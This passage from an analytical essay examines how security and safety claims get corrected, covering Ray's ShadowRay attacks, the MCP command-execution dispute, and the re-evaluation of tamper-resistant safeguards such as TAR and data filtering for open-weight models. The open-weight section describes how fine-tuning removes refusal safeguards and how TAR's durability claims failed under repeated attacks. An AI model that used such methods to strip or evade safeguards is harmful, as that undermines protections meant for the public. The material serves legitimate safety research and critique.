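The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported three flaws to Anyscale on 28 August and published them on 27 November. One was the missing authentication, which was assigned CVE-2023-48022. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had sent two similar reports through the bounty site huntr, but neither led to a finding because Anyscale considered the behaviour intended.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) appeared three days after Bishop Fox's advisory. By then, researchers had reported five flaws, and Anyscale had fixed four. It classed those four as bugs rather than vulnerabilities, because anyone who could send the dashboard a request could already use it to run any code. In its opinion, the fifth, the missing authentication, was not a vulnerability "or even a bug".

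Anyscale was right that the four bugs added little, but only because the fifth had already left Ray open. One of the four let an outsider read files on the cluster, which gave nothing extra to someone who could already run commands there. If Ray had checked who was connecting, this bug could have been a way around the check.

Anyscale also said it had left out authentication because it feared that users would trust the feature too much and get "the facade of security" without securing their networks. Experience with the AngularJS sandbox gives this fear some support. But Anyscale accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer.

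Its objection is still in the official record. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) has the "disputed" tag and a note that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". The entry names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although later versions behaved the same way. It also classifies the flaw as server-side request forgery, which was another of Bishop Fox's three findings. Bishop Fox had swapped the two CVE numbers and corrected them a week later, so the wrong category may come from that mistake.

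An internet-facing cluster was never in K, the set of situations that a project claims its safeguards cover, so on a strict reading Ray had no overclaim to correct. However, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that Ray's own guide to deployment on Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines, encouraged people to open the dashboard to other machines. Doing so is safe only behind a firewall. Anyone who followed the guide without reading the security page could have set up the kind of cluster that Anyscale said nobody should run.

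### The first ShadowRay attacks

Oligo, which sells software that monitors running programs for attacks, published its findings in March 2024 and named the flaw ShadowRay. Its researchers could see much of what had happened by looking at dashboards that anyone could open, which often displayed the history of past jobs, including the attackers' commands.

Most of the clusters Oligo identified were mining cryptocurrency for the attackers or running programs that gave them continuing control. Oligo also found database passwords, private login keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Commands in the job history showed that attackers had copied files of scrambled passwords. For many of the other secrets, Oligo showed only that attackers could have taken them.

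Oligo estimated that the affected machines might be worth almost a billion dollars, based partly on a rental price of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. At that price, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. The estimate describes the hardware's rental value, not the owners' losses or the attackers' earnings.

Oligo also wrote that attackers had been active for at least seven months. The first mining program it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The earlier start date came from records that an internet address had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023. The attackers' preparations may therefore have begun before Bishop Fox published, but the records don't prove that they had broken into a cluster by that date.

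Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) gives an independent count of 315 affected hosts on 28 March. This is far below the "thousands" of compromised servers in Oligo's headline, but close to the "hundreds of compromised clusters" in its text. All three figures could be right, because one visible dashboard can control many machines that an internet scan would not detect.

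### What the "disputed" label did

Oligo argued that the "disputed" label had hidden the danger. Many scanners skip disputed CVEs, so a company could scan its software, get no alert and conclude that Ray was safe. Oligo also spoke to industry experts who had not heard of the job interface or the CVE.

The best evidence for this is that OSV, a public vulnerability database that many tools use, had no entry for the flaw in 2024, and Oligo asked why. OSV now has an entry, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which is marked as disputed. OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* shows that GitHub did not review its own advisory until 30 September 2025, almost two years after the flaw became public.

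Oligo did not name the scanners that failed to flag the flaw or measure how many users would have acted on an alert. It also had a commercial reason to stress the weakness of scanners, since its own product works differently. No version of Ray fixed the flaw, so users who got an alert would have had to check the network, as Anyscale had recommended all along. Even so, they would have learned from the alert that there was something to check. The CVE Program does not decide who is right in a dispute, but dropping every disputed entry from a scanner has the same effect as siding with the vendor.

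### The second campaign and the count of 200,000

Oligo's second report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), came out on 18 November 2025 and described different attackers using the same open interface, possibly since September 2024. Compromised clusters searched for other clusters to attack, so the campaign spread by itself. The attackers shut down rival miners and limited their own processor use to about 60% to avoid notice. They also stole database passwords and used some machines to flood other systems with traffic. One cluster had more than a thousand machines. Another server held a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and data.

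GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. The attackers were using GitHub by 10 November. After GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened another account within two hours.

To measure exposure, the researchers used Shodan, a search engine that records which machines answer on the internet.

| Source | Date | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security | March 2024 | Compromised clusters | Hundreds |
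| Oligo Security | March 2024 | Compromised servers | Thousands |
| Censys | 28 March 2024 | Affected hosts | 315 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray servers visible on the internet | More than 200,000, or more than 230,000 |

The last row gives two numbers because both appear in the same report. Neither is a count of victims, because Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only "a portion" of the servers as vulnerable or compromised, without saying how large, and noted that some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. They described the growth since 2024 as tenfold in one place, but elsewhere as a rise from a few thousand, which would be far more than tenfold. Exposure probably grew a lot, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

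The report partly supports Anyscale's defence that the behaviour is intended. Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed" and called the problem "a configuration vulnerability at scale". They blamed the lack of a patch together with the assumption that users would secure their own clusters.

### Warnings, a port checker and tokens

Anyscale changed the documentation first. According to Bishop Fox, the company had added warnings about exposing Ray's services by 4 December 2023. A copy of Ray's security page from April 2024 states that security "must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and that anyone who can reach the services can run code. The August 2026 version keeps these statements and also recommends turning on authentication, but describes it as "not an alternative" to a controlled network.

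After Oligo's first report, Anyscale released a tool that helps users find exposed clusters. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* describes a script that lists the ports, or numbered entry points, that Ray is using on a machine, and a server outside the network that tries to connect to them. Anyscale noted that an "OK" doesn't guarantee that the cluster is closed, because a firewall may redirect traffic from a different port. A warning doesn't prove danger either, because the tool can't detect whether the program that answers is Ray or whether it requires a password. Anyscale planned to include these checks in Ray 2.11. The tool's weakness was that people would run it only if they already suspected a problem.

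Ray 2.52.0 added authentication on 26 November 2025, nearly two years after Anyscale had promised it. Each cluster has a token, a secret string that every machine and user must present. Anyscale had announced the feature three days after Oligo's second report. Three days is too little time to build a system covering all of Ray's components, so the report almost certainly didn't prompt the feature, though it may have affected when Anyscale announced it.

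Anyscale had earlier worried about a facade of security, but the announcement was less careful. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that every server component "now enforces authentication" and that the feature would ship as "an opt-out". But authentication was off unless a user turned it on, so the announcement told users that they had protection when most of them did not. Ray's *Token Authentication* still listed "disabled" as the default in May 2026.

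Outsiders objected to the default itself. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Jonathan Leitschuh with reporting it as a vulnerability, rated 9.3 out of 10. VulnCheck also notes that the vendor plans to change the default.

### A flaw that reached clusters on laptops

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explained that a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's laptop if the developer visited it while running Ray. Ray had a check meant to block requests from web pages, but researchers found a way around it in Firefox and Safari. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw.

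This weakens Anyscale's argument from 2023. Some of the affected developers had presumably followed the documentation and kept Ray off the internet, but the attack reached them through their own browsers. If anyone who can send Ray a request is entitled to run code, the malicious page was using the product as designed, yet Anyscale sensibly treated the flaw as a vulnerability. Its view of authentication had also changed. In 2023 it wrote that organisations should not rely on controls within Ray, but Saglam called isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other".

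### Whether the default changed

The default has partly changed. pepy.tech's *ray*, a page of download statistics, lists 2 October 2026 as the release date of version 2.59.0. According to Ray's guide to tokens, this version turns on authentication when a Python program starts a new cluster on the developer's own machine. If someone starts a cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray still starts it without authentication and only logs a warning.

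In a later edition of the guide, from 22 November, Ray's developers describe version 2.61, which extends authentication to every cluster. In that version, the command that previously gave a warning will stop with an error if it finds no token.

| Date | Change | Who is protected without changing a setting |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Stronger warnings in the documentation | Nobody |
| March 2024 | Port checker | Nobody |
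| 26 November 2025 | Ray 2.52.0 adds tokens, off by default | Nobody |
| 2 October 2026 | Ray 2.59.0 turns tokens on for some local clusters | Developers who start Ray from a Python program |
| Version 2.61 | Tokens on for every cluster | Everyone who upgrades and does not opt out |

The October change does little for the clusters that ShadowRay attacked, because they were mostly shared systems of many machines. Upgrading will also take time. Version 2.56.1, which predates the new default, had the largest share of downloads in the quarter that pepy.tech covers, although those numbers include automated builds.

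The developers had reason to go slowly. In Ray 2.61, a machine without the right token can't join its cluster, so a careless upgrade could stop a company's work. PyTorch accepted similar breakage when it changed its loader's default. Tokens also offer limited protection, because they don't expire and an eavesdropper can read them on an unencrypted connection.

### OX Security and the Model Context Protocol

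In April 2026 the security firm OX Security made a similar complaint about the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to let agents find and call tools. In the protocol's local mode, called STDIO, an application runs a command from its settings to start a tool server as a separate program on the same computer, then exchanges text with it.

OX Security's *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system* (2026) objects that the software runs any command it finds in the setting for starting a tool server. If the command doesn't start one, the software returns an error, but only after running it. Anyone who can change the setting can therefore run commands on the machine.

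OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the firm ran commands on six live platforms and that this work led to more than ten CVEs rated high or critical. OX counted more than 7,000 exposed servers, so the 200,000 in the title is an upper estimate. VentureBeat's headline, *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, left out "up to". Several code editors were vulnerable, according to OX, but the attack worked without user action only in Windsurf.

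OX reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol, called its behaviour a secure default and made developers responsible for checking the commands. The only word VentureBeat found on the record from Anthropic itself was "expected". Anthropic had issued no separate public statement and did not answer VentureBeat's request for comment. It is therefore reasonably clear that Anthropic refused to change the design, but its reasoning is known mainly through OX, which criticised it. Neither account shows whether Anthropic reworded any of its security guidance. Establishing that would require dated copies from before and after the report, like those of Ray's security page.

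Anthropic's position is easier to defend than Anyscale's was. A program that starts other programs has to run commands, and a user who edits the settings on their own computer could run the same command directly. The danger arises when a product lets a stranger, or text a stranger wrote, change those settings. The makers of that product are in the best position to prevent this.

OX argues that too many developers won't secure their own products. It sent more than 30 reports to separate projects, and proposed that Anthropic's official software either accept only a fixed list of commands or start only servers declared in advance. Either change could protect many products at once. But a list of commands would protect less if it included Python or another general-purpose interpreter, which can run almost anything. Starting only declared servers seems more promising, as long as an attacker can't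 edit the declarations.

Ray's users had one disputed CVE and no fixed version to install. In the other dispute, OX obtained CVEs for individual products, whose makers could issue fixes that scanners would recognise.

### Honest limits and the people who miss them

A clearly stated limit is useful to people who read it. Google Cloud quoted Ray's position that security belongs outside the cluster and then published advice on how to provide it. Red Hat went further and built Ray's network advice into its OpenShift AI platform, which applies the protections automatically. If Anyscale had called Ray secure, both companies might have done less. The statement also remained accurate after the attacks on exposed clusters, because those attacks worked in the way it described.

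But Google and Red Hat have security teams. Oligo pointed out that people who build AI systems are often not security specialists, and Ray appeals to them because it spares them from managing machines by hand. These users are the least likely to look for a page about network isolation and the most likely to copy a deployment guide.

Authentication that is on by default protects operators who expose a cluster by accident, whom a disclaimer doesn't reach. Suppose that 1,000 clusters are on the internet by accident and that one operator in ten changes the authentication setting. If authentication is off by default, 900 clusters stay open. If it is on, at most 100 are open. The real proportions are unknown, but the difference is large whenever most operators leave the setting alone.

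Anyscale's fear of false confidence deserves some weight, because once every cluster requires a token, some operators may decide that a firewall is unnecessary and send the token over an unencrypted connection. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Even those operators' clusters would be harder to attack than the ones in Oligo's reports, which required no token.

The project can also keep its narrow claim and show it to more people. In version 2.61, if an operator turns authentication off, the main machine will log a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it. Anyscale had published the same warning since 2023, but only in the documentation.

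## Tamper-resistant open-weight models and research replication

Ray's developers can change a default in their next release, and operators get the change when they upgrade, but the publishers of an open-weight AI model can't change copies people have already downloaded. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are in a file that anyone can download, alter and run. Claims about safeguards for such models often appear in research papers, and outsiders can check those claims if the researchers also publish their code and weights.

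### Why anyone can retrain an open-weight model

In each training step, a program gives the model a batch of examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. Anyone with the weights can continue training the model on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. A hospital might fine-tune a model to teach it the hospital's terminology, but a few steps can also be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, describes how quickly the safety group Alice and the Financial Times got past the protections of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

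Publishers can't monitor or filter a model that runs on someone else's computer, so they have to build any safeguard into the weights. A tamper-resistant safeguard is meant to survive changes to the weights, or at least to be hard to remove. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this with the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time.

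### The claim of "thousands of steps"

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called TAR. They first trained a model to process text about weapons as if it were random noise. Then, in each of 750 rounds, they simulated an attacker retraining the model for 64 steps, and adjusted the original weights so that the attacker's copy would still be as uncertain as possible about such text. They also trained the model to keep its other abilities.

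The assumed attacker had full access to the weights but much less computing power than the original training required. Success was measured with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that test expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything hazardous. Guessing scores 25%.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" claimed in its 2024 abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The experiments covered 28 attacks, mostly of 1,000 steps and some of 5,000. After these attacks, the protected models averaged 27.6% on chemistry and 29.5% on cybersecurity. The paper later acknowledged that two attacks had succeeded. Both used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights.

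### How the results changed on re-evaluation

Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google tested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. They chose these two because the developers had clearly stated their threat models and the conditions for failure, and they kept their attacks within those threat models.

Qi and colleagues first reran published attacks on the published models with the original code, changing only the order of the training examples. In the original paper, two of the three TAR attacks they repeated had failed completely, and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The original results were within the range of the new ones, so they were genuine, but one run was not enough to measure how much the outcome varied.

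That variation helps an attacker, who can try several times and keep the best result. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. An attack that works 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Averaging also made TAR look stronger than it was. Of the 28 biology attacks, 20 used the same dataset with different settings, and only two used the lower-compute form of retraining that was known to work. If 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, barely above guessing, but an attacker would need only one of the two that worked. Like the result of Microsoft's 60-prompt benchmark, the average depended on what the developers chose to test.

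The training software, small changes to the training schedule and the format of the questions also affected the results. The first TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format before any retraining. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another model read its answers, it scored above 45%. Retraining on harmless text also restored much of the missing knowledge, which suggests that the model had never "unlearned" it.

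The safeguard also damaged abilities that it was supposed to preserve, as Qi and colleagues found when they tested both published versions of the model:

| Measure | No TAR | First TAR model | Second TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
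| Unnatural wording in answers to basic biology questions (higher is worse) | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

Qi and colleagues conclude that developers who claim a safeguard is durable should specify which changes to the weights it resists, and whether it protects against accidental damage, a limited set of attacks or any attacker. They want developers to support the claim with repeated runs, attacks designed for the particular safeguard, and several measures of both safety and usefulness, and to emphasise the worst result over the average. They accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases.

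### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Before publishing their critique, Qi and colleagues checked with the developers that they had implemented the methods correctly. At the TAR team's request, they used its second model for most tests. The TAR team had released that model after discovering that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of the biology it was trying to remove, a problem it recorded in the project's repository on 14 October 2024. The new model no longer scored higher in the chat format, but its answers to basic biology questions were often nonsense.

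Tamirisa and colleagues posted a revised paper on 10 February 2025, about two months after the critique:

| Part of the claim | 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining resisted, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Number of test attacks | 28 | 26 |
| General conclusion | Tamper-resistance "is a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

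In an appendix, TAR's developers credit Qi and colleagues with finding that the results varied, and explain why their own tests had missed it. A standard software component had ignored their settings for shuffling the training examples, so the test attacks used orders the model had already seen during TAR training. After they corrected this, TAR's resistance was consistent across runs for the first 500 steps but varied by step 1,000. This explanation is more useful than the new wording alone because other researchers can check their own tests for the same fault.

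The appendix does not explain why the number of attacks fell from 28 to 26. The two successful attacks had been numbers 27 and 28 on the earlier list, so the team may have dropped them, which would leave the most important attacks out of the new average. Even with 26 attacks, the revised paper reports an average biology score of 35.2% after retraining, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model.

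The revised claim is much more accurate, but the safeguard it describes offers little protection against a determined attacker, who can continue past 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that attackers can eventually get around tamper-resistance.

### Deep Ignorance and its stated limit

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent models from learning the hazardous material by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered data. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

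"Deep Ignorance" limits its claim in the abstract to resistance against "up to 10,000 steps and 300M tokens" of retraining on text related to biological threats. (A token is a word or part of a word.) This was more than ten times what the safeguards in its comparison could withstand. The paper left TAR out of the comparison because TAR was expensive and delicate to use, and earlier tests had found it weak against retraining.

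They also question whether 10,000 steps is enough, calling it "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more for little extra money. The full attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost at about $200, or roughly $6 per processor-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training text to be harder to get than computing time. They say the weapons-related datasets and tests that they and the TAR team used cost more than $200,000 to create. This argument is reasonable, but the text would be easier to get if one group collected it and shared it.

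The tests stopped at 10,000 steps, so that limit is not a measured breaking point. O'Brien and colleagues warn that other attacks could work better, and they found that none of their models withstood retraining combined with relevant text in the prompt. They stated the limit prominently, which made it easy for others to repeat. The University of Oxford's public announcement included the 10,000 steps and described them as equivalent to up to 25,000 research papers.

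### Later tests of filtering and other safeguards

Later research has qualified the reasons for this resistance and its scope more than the number itself. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the published *Deep Ignorance* models. Two sets of weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to retraining. The researchers rewrote an unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers or removing any knowledge, and it then relearned the material more slowly than the filtered model. They conclude that missing information may not be the only reason the filtered models resisted retraining for longer, but they limit this conclusion to their own runs and computing budget.

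*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests filtering on models of proteins instead of text. Retraining on the excluded viral proteins restored almost all the lost performance, but larger models needed more compute to recover it. This supports describing filtering as a delay and suggests that the delay may grow with model size. The study still ranks strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

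In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. For a model with a billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much retraining text as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. Other researchers can test this ratio, but a buyer would also need to know how much text it takes to defeat filtering alone, because 20 times a small amount may still be easy for an attacker to obtain.

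Independent tests tend to be harsher than developers' own. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) cite a review in which developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best safeguards withstood several hundred. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of attack on 21 models, including one protected with TAR, and searched for the best settings for each attack. Every model scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance, while losing at most 10% of its general ability. They measured whether models refused harmful requests, so their results don't directly test the filtered models or TAR's claim about weapons knowledge.

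Two other projects concern what researchers should measure. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is too narrow a goal, because users can also manipulate prompts or a model's internal activity with far fewer resources. *TamperTest* measures a model throughout retraining, which would show whether a safeguard fails gradually or all at once.

### Correcting papers, repositories and model cards

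Anyone can propose new wording for a project's documentation on GitHub, but only the authors can revise a paper. Critics usually have to write another paper, which takes longer but gives them space to present experiments. In this case, the same conference accepted both papers in 2025, and the conference version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* has the narrower abstract. Published weights and code made the correction possible by letting Qi and colleagues test the actual models. The 2026 critique of *Deep Ignorance* also relied on published models.

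Readers can easily miss a revised claim in a paper. The page for the TAR preprint lists four dated versions and keeps the old ones, but its comment field contains only a link to the project's website. A reader has to compare two versions to notice that "thousands" became "hundreds", whereas GitHub highlights the changed words in a document. Research claims also have no equivalent of a CVE alert. An Aalto University seminar page, *Tamper Resistant Safeguards for Open Weight LLMs*, still has the abstract with "thousands of steps" above a link to the paper, where the wording is now "hundreds".

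Citations can make this worse. The citation Tamirisa and colleagues provide in their repository gives the year 2024 but no version number, so readers of a later paper that uses it can't tell which claim that paper relies on.

Revising a paper also does not update the repository or the model card, the description published beside a model's weights. These pages matter because people can download the weights without opening the paper. The TAR team recorded the contaminated data in its repository four months before revising the paper, but the 500-step limit came later and would need its own entry there and on each model card. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues were still testing weights that the TAR team had released.

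Most developers of leading open-weight models have published no claim of this kind for outsiders to correct. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that they comprehensively test what their models can do with the safeguards removed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarially retraining it before release.

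## Who has reason to press for a correction and who resists it

Qi and colleagues gained a conference paper by testing TAR, while the TAR team stood to lose the main claim of its own paper. People in the other cases had different reasons to press for a correction or to delay it. Each delay in the table starts from the date of a report that bears on the claim.

| Case | Critic | Route | What the critic gained | What the maintainers stood to lose | Time until the claim changed |
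|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AngularJS | Gareth Heyes and other researchers | Published escapes | Reputation | A feature that developers relied on | 7–8 months from the January 2016 escape |
| vm2 | SeungHyun Lee | Private report | A CVE and credit | The whole project | 7 weeks |
| Cryptocat | Steve Thomas | Private report, then a published attack | A bounty and public thanks | Users' trust | A few weeks |
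| PyTorch's loader | Ji'an Zhou | Security advisory | A CVE and a conference talk | The word "secure" | 6 months |
| safetensors | Trail of Bits | Commissioned audit | A fee | Wider adoption of the format | Claim kept; most faults fixed in a month |
| picklescan | JFrog, Promptfoo and others | Reports and advisories | CVEs and publicity for rival scanners | Confidence in the scan | No change |
| smolagents | huntr, NCC Group, JFrog and VulDB | Bounty site, analysis and advisories | $250 for one report; CVEs; publicity | A convenient default | More than 9 months |
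| Microsoft's toolkit | A foundation reviewer | Public application thread | No visible reward | The foundation's approval | Application corrected, date unknown; launch claim unchanged |
| Ray | Bishop Fox | Private report, then an advisory | CVEs and publicity | Easy set-up | 14 weeks |
| Model Context Protocol | OX Security | Reports to Anthropic and other developers | More than ten CVEs and publicity | A simple design | No recorded change |
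| TAR | Qi and colleagues | Research paper | A conference paper | The paper's main claim | 2 months |

These cases can't show how often outsiders succeed, because corrections that left a public record are overrepresented. If a maintainer rewords a sentence after a private email, outsiders see at most an unexplained edit. A critic who gets no reply may give up without publishing anything. Some overclaims survive because nobody has tested them, and those can't appear in the table.

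The delays are biased too. The seven with dates have a median of 14 weeks, but if the unchanged claims about picklescan, the Model Context Protocol and Microsoft's toolkit all take longer than those seven, the median of the ten will be about seven months. A short delay also doesn't prove that the critic caused the change.

### Rewards for a demonstrated break

A researcher who breaks a sandbox can earn a bounty and a CVE number, but usually gets neither for pointing out that a README's safety claim is too broad, even if narrowing the claim would protect more users than another patch.

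*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the policies of 264 companies that build AI products. About 40% paid for valid reports. The study's list of vulnerability types does not include inaccurate safety claims. Eight companies excluded AI reports that did not demonstrate enough impact, and five excluded problems that researchers could not reproduce. A complaint about wording would have little chance under such rules unless it came with a working attack.

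A dispute over curl, an open-source data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, shows that CVE numbers are valuable in themselves. The maintainers decide which reported bugs deserve a number, and they turn many down. curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November 2026 they confirmed only five of 45 possible vulnerabilities from an AI scanner.

In an earlier case, on 8 December 2025, curl's maintainers fixed a mistake in how curl checks a website's certificate, but they thought an attack was too unlikely to deserve a CVE. Two months later they learned that the reporter had appealed to MITRE. The code was already fixed, so the dispute was only about the CVE. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and sided with them on 24 June 2026. Stenberg declined to guess why the reporter wanted a CVE so much. Credit is one possible reason,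 though a CVE would also have alerted people who still used the old version.

The same system gives maintainers a reason to narrow their claims. "If the problem is documented, then it likely isn't a vulnerability," Stenberg tells people who want to report flaws in open-source projects. Maintainers are therefore tempted to write a disclaimer so broad that no reported flaw could count as a vulnerability.

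### Publicity and its costs

Security firms use their findings as advertising. AISLE, which sells AI tools that look for flaws, promotes its 29 valid findings in curl and, on the same page, invites readers to see what the product would find in their own code. This commercial interest funds a lot of scrutiny that projects get for free. It also helps explain why JFrog described flaws with existing fixes as "zero-day" and why Oligo cited thousands of servers in its headline about Ray.

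Publicity can also put users at risk. Willison (2026), a software developer who collects security news, quotes the PHP Foundation's account of two serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of websites. On 20 October 2026, the flaws' CVE numbers leaked, along with a wrong release time and an inflated severity score. Calif, one of the firms that had reported the flaws, then accidentally published a video of its attack the evening before the patch came out. According to the foundation, the video helped others develop working attacks faster.

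A critic who only wants a sentence changed seldom faces this problem, because attackers learn little from a proposal to replace "safe" with "safer".

### Foundations and buyers

The OpenSSF reviewer didn't need an exploit to get Microsoft's application corrected, because the foundation could refuse it. Paying customers have similar leverage. Stenberg and a few other curl developers sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. But most companies that use an open-source tool have no contract with its maintainers, so they have no payment to withhold.

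Commercial users also seem reluctant to buy that influence. In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest, but promised to keep supporting paying customers. A company worried about the pause could have bought a contract, but no new customer signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though many of them may not have noticed the pause.

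### Reports that nobody answers

At some projects, the only resistance to a correction is that nobody replies. Tenable's *Never Trust User Inputs*, a security company's post from 2024 or earlier, describes previously unknown flaws in several AI projects that were very popular on GitHub. Tenable tried many times to report them privately, but the maintainers answered late or not at all. Tenable blames a culture that values fast delivery over security. The company sells security tools for AI software. It doesn't give the number of projects or name those that stayed silent, so the post is good evidence that the problem existed but not of how common it was.

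Piao and colleagues studied companies rather than volunteer projects, and found no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of the 264 (36%). The share was 68% among sellers of data science and machine-learning platforms, but 8% among companies that provide models. The researchers may have missed some channels, but a critic probably would have missed them too.

Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Those that did often excluded the problems most closely related to what a model says:

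| Kind of report | Times included | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model by extracting it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Seven companies excluded a problem because the model was behaving as expected, much as Anyscale argued that Ray was meant to run code. Google writes in its policy that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". OpenAI explains in its own that developers can't fix such problems directly, the way they would fix an ordinary bug.

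That is a reasonable ground for not paying a bounty but a poor one for leaving a claim unchanged, because a company that can't prevent jailbreaks can still stop advertising that its model refuses harmful requests. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent people with AI complaints to a separate, unpaid channel. Critics of a safety claim could try that channel, although Piao and colleagues did not examine what happens to the messages.

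Maintainers may also stay silent because they lack time. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work that each plausible report requires: checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the bug appeared, drafting an advisory and discussing it all with the reporter. Rewording a sentence takes far less work, but a maintainer still has to check whether the critic is right.

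### What European law adds

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives some publishers a legal reason to state the limits of their software. Manufacturers must tell users about a product's security properties and about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant risks. They must also ship the product with secure default settings. If that rule applied to an agent toolkit that allows every action until someone loads a policy, the publisher would have trouble defending the default.

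Whether it applies depends on the publisher's role:

| Role | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Someone who supplies software commercially | Secure defaults, information about risks, security updates, reports of exploited flaws | €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use | A documented security policy, cooperation with authorities, some reporting | None |
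| Non-commercial developer | A person who publishes free software without making money from it | None | None |

People who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties either. The law entered into force in December 2024, but most of its requirements, including those on user information and default settings, apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. Stewards share this duty to the extent that they take part in development or run the systems that developers use.

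The European Commission explained the roles in non-binding guidance of 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a company that offers both free and paid versions of its software has a steward's duties for the free one, while a private person who does the same has no duties for it. Selling support separately or putting a donation link on a website doesn't make a developer a manufacturer. But free software can count as commercial if its publisher uses it to make money from other products, which may matter for companies that give away AI tools to attract customers to their cloud services.

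It is still unclear which organisations count as stewards. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give a project only incidental support.

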